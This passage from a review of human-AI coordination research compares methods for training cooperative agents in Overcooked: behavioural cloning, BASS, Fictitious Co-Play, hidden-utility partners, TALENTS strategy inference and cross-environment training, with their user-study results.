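| Policy | Familiar group | Unfamiliar group | Real people |
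|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 21.3% | 14.3% | – |
| Recurrent network | 23.7% | 16.4% | – |
| Diffusion policy | 32.3% | 25.6% | 38.6% |
| BASS | 35.0% | 30.1% | 65.1% |

The three plain clones lost between a fifth and a third of their performance when paired with a partner from the other group, even though both groups had played on the same maps. The diffusion policy did better with real people than with clones, presumably because people worked around some of its mistakes. But the players also spent more time waiting for help with large objects.

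Kang and colleagues' method, BASS, lost less. It finds moments in two recordings where one player makes almost the same movement, then swaps the other player's movements between them. This shows the learner different partner behaviour compatible with its own. During play, the policy proposes four actions, and other networks predict the partner's move and the result. BASS chooses the action that should bring the objects closest to their destination, so it combines cloning with a very short plan that accounts for the partner.

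The difference was clearest in specific failures. The diffusion policy failed to let go of an object during handovers in 80% of the cases the team inspected, compared with 34% for BASS. BASS made a smaller difference in failures to help a partner with a heavy object, which fell from 69% to 56%.

The team also compared the variety in recordings by its 36 participants, by experts, and by reinforcement-learning agents. The participants' recordings varied most on all four measures. The team did not include a planner, but one that always picks the most efficient movement would probably vary even less.

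### Varying the partners

If the main problem is that agents train with too narrow a range of partners, human data may not be necessary. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested this with a method called Fictitious Co-Play:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point.
2. Save each one at the beginning of training, at the point where it earns half its final score, and at the end.
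3. Freeze these 96 partners.
4. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning to play well with all of them.

Agents that train separately settle on different habits, such as which way to circle a kitchen. Versions of them saved during training add different levels of skill, from random to expert. Since these partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them.

In the main test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games of Overcooked with various agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup, more than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a model cloned from human play. People also preferred it to all three. One participant reported that some agents went around people, while others stood still until the person moved.

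The less skilled partners were essential. A person who is still learning the controls is more like a half-trained agent than an expert one. When the team trained an agent with only the 32 fully trained partners, its deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a simulated person and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that acted at random.

This supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues thought unlikely, that much of the benefit of a human clone comes from the variety of situations it creates. But it doesn't show that human data adds nothing. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half of them for the clone that trained the competing agent, whereas the earlier study used about eight games per clone. The newer clones still scored higher than the earlier ones in three kitchens, but lower in the other two.

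The result also suggests that planner data could be more useful if the simulated partners varied in speed, route and competence, and the planner responded to each one. The planner would need a model of how each partner will act, which a simulator can provide. Strouse and colleagues used only reinforcement learning, so their study doesn't show whether a policy cloned from such data would work as well.

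*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) takes the search for variety further with CoMeDi, a method that favours partners with incompatible habits. In the paper's Overcooked test, CoMeDi's agent was the only one with which people scored significantly higher than with an expert human partner, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045).

### Partners with preferences of their own

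The partners in Fictitious Co-Play vary, but all of them learned to maximise the game's score. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* that this leaves out people with other goals.

One study used a kitchen where the cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away. Every partner trained by self-play learned to make only onion soup, so the Fictitious Co-Play agent did too. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent sometimes added an onion, which ruined the order.

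Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each training partner a secret reward:

$$R_w=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k$$

Here $\phi_k$ records whether event $k$ has just happened, such as picking up a tomato or delivering soup, and $w_k$ is a random weight. A partner with a large weight for picking up tomatoes will fetch them even when onions would earn more. The other agent in the pair still tries to maximise the real score. The team removed partners that behaved too much alike, added an equal number of ordinary partners to those that remained, and trained the final agent with all of them.

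The new agent and a scripted partner that put only tomatoes in the pot scored 278 points together, compared with 16 for Fictitious Co-Play and 23 for the best of the other methods. Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, then played with the agents. People in the tomato kitchen sometimes started a tomato soup, and only the new agent ever added another tomato to it. When people preferred onions, the new agent still scored nearly as well as Fictitious Co-Play (340 points compared with 344).

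In another kitchen with several recipes, the new agent's teams scored 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 for the others. In two of the three kitchens that had only onions, all the agents did about equally well. The advantage therefore depends on how much room a task leaves for preferences. The method also needs someone to list the events people might care about, so it replaces human data with the designer's guesses about people. Listing these events is easy in a kitchen with two ingredients, but people can have preferences about far more things in a household.

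A planner could also produce partners like these if a programmer changed the goal or the cost of each action. Default planner demonstrations, like self-play, leave out such preferences because every action serves the official goal.

### Working out who the partner is

An agent that has trained with many kinds of partner still has to recognise which kind it is working with. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents TALENTS, a method that makes this step explicit. It groups behaviour from games between artificial agents into strategies and trains a cook that can respond to each one.

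During a game, TALENTS gives each strategy a weight and updates the weights after every action the partner takes:

$$w_c\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\frac{w_c\,p_c(a)^{\eta}}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(a)^{\eta}}+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $p_c(a)$ is the probability that a partner with strategy $c$ would take the observed action $a$, $K$ is the number of strategies, and $\eta$ controls how strongly each action counts. The fraction alone is Bayes' rule when $\eta=1$. The rest of the formula divides a small part $\alpha$ of the total weight equally among the strategies, so no strategy's weight drops to zero.

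The sharing matters when people switch strategies. Suppose there are two strategies, and each action is four times as likely under the one the partner is using. If the partner follows the first strategy for 50 actions and then switches, it takes another 50 actions under Bayes' rule alone for the two to become equally probable again. With sharing at $\alpha=0.05$, the second strategy becomes the more probable one after three.

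The researchers tested TALENTS with 119 participants in a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, orders that expire and food that can burn. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of two other agents, one trained directly with a varied set of partners and one that also used a generative model of partners. Participants rated TALENTS as more trustworthy and easier to work with than the directly trained agent.

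In tests with artificial partners, TALENTS scored 28 points in Forced Coordination, compared with 70 for the directly trained agent. Li and colleagues suggest that adapting to many kinds of partner is less useful in a kitchen where each cook must stick to a fixed role.

### Varying the kitchen as well

In these Overcooked studies, people usually played with the agents in kitchens where the agents had trained. A household robot will have to work with an unfamiliar person in an unfamiliar room. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained agents for unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar environments at once.

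Cross-Environment Co-Play follows the same two stages as Fictitious Co-Play but generates new kitchens throughout. It uses six partners, each saved at three stages of training. The final agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like after the next step. Since that depends on both players, the agent has to learn something about its partner to predict it well.

The team then asked 73 people to play in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, for one game with each of six agents. Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and two other methods had trained in the kitchen used for the test. Cross-Environment Co-Play had never trained in either kitchen, but it scored significantly higher than all four, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

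It also beat an agent trained by self-play across many kitchens. Carroll and colleagues had proposed this kind of training in 2019 because they thought an agent that has to work everywhere might learn more general ways of coordinating. Varying the kitchens evidently wasn't enough on its own, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining gain came from varied partners and how much from the prediction task. In tests between artificial agents, removing the prediction task clearly lowered the score.

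Zhang and colleagues compared how differently each method's training partners acted in the same situation. The new method's partners were no more varied than those of Fictitious Co-Play. CoMeDi's partners were much more varied, yet its agent did worse with people. Variety among partners may therefore matter less than whether the agent learns to respond to their differences. In Coordination Ring, for example, the new method's agent put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled enough to help fill it. With a less skilled partner, it walked to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.
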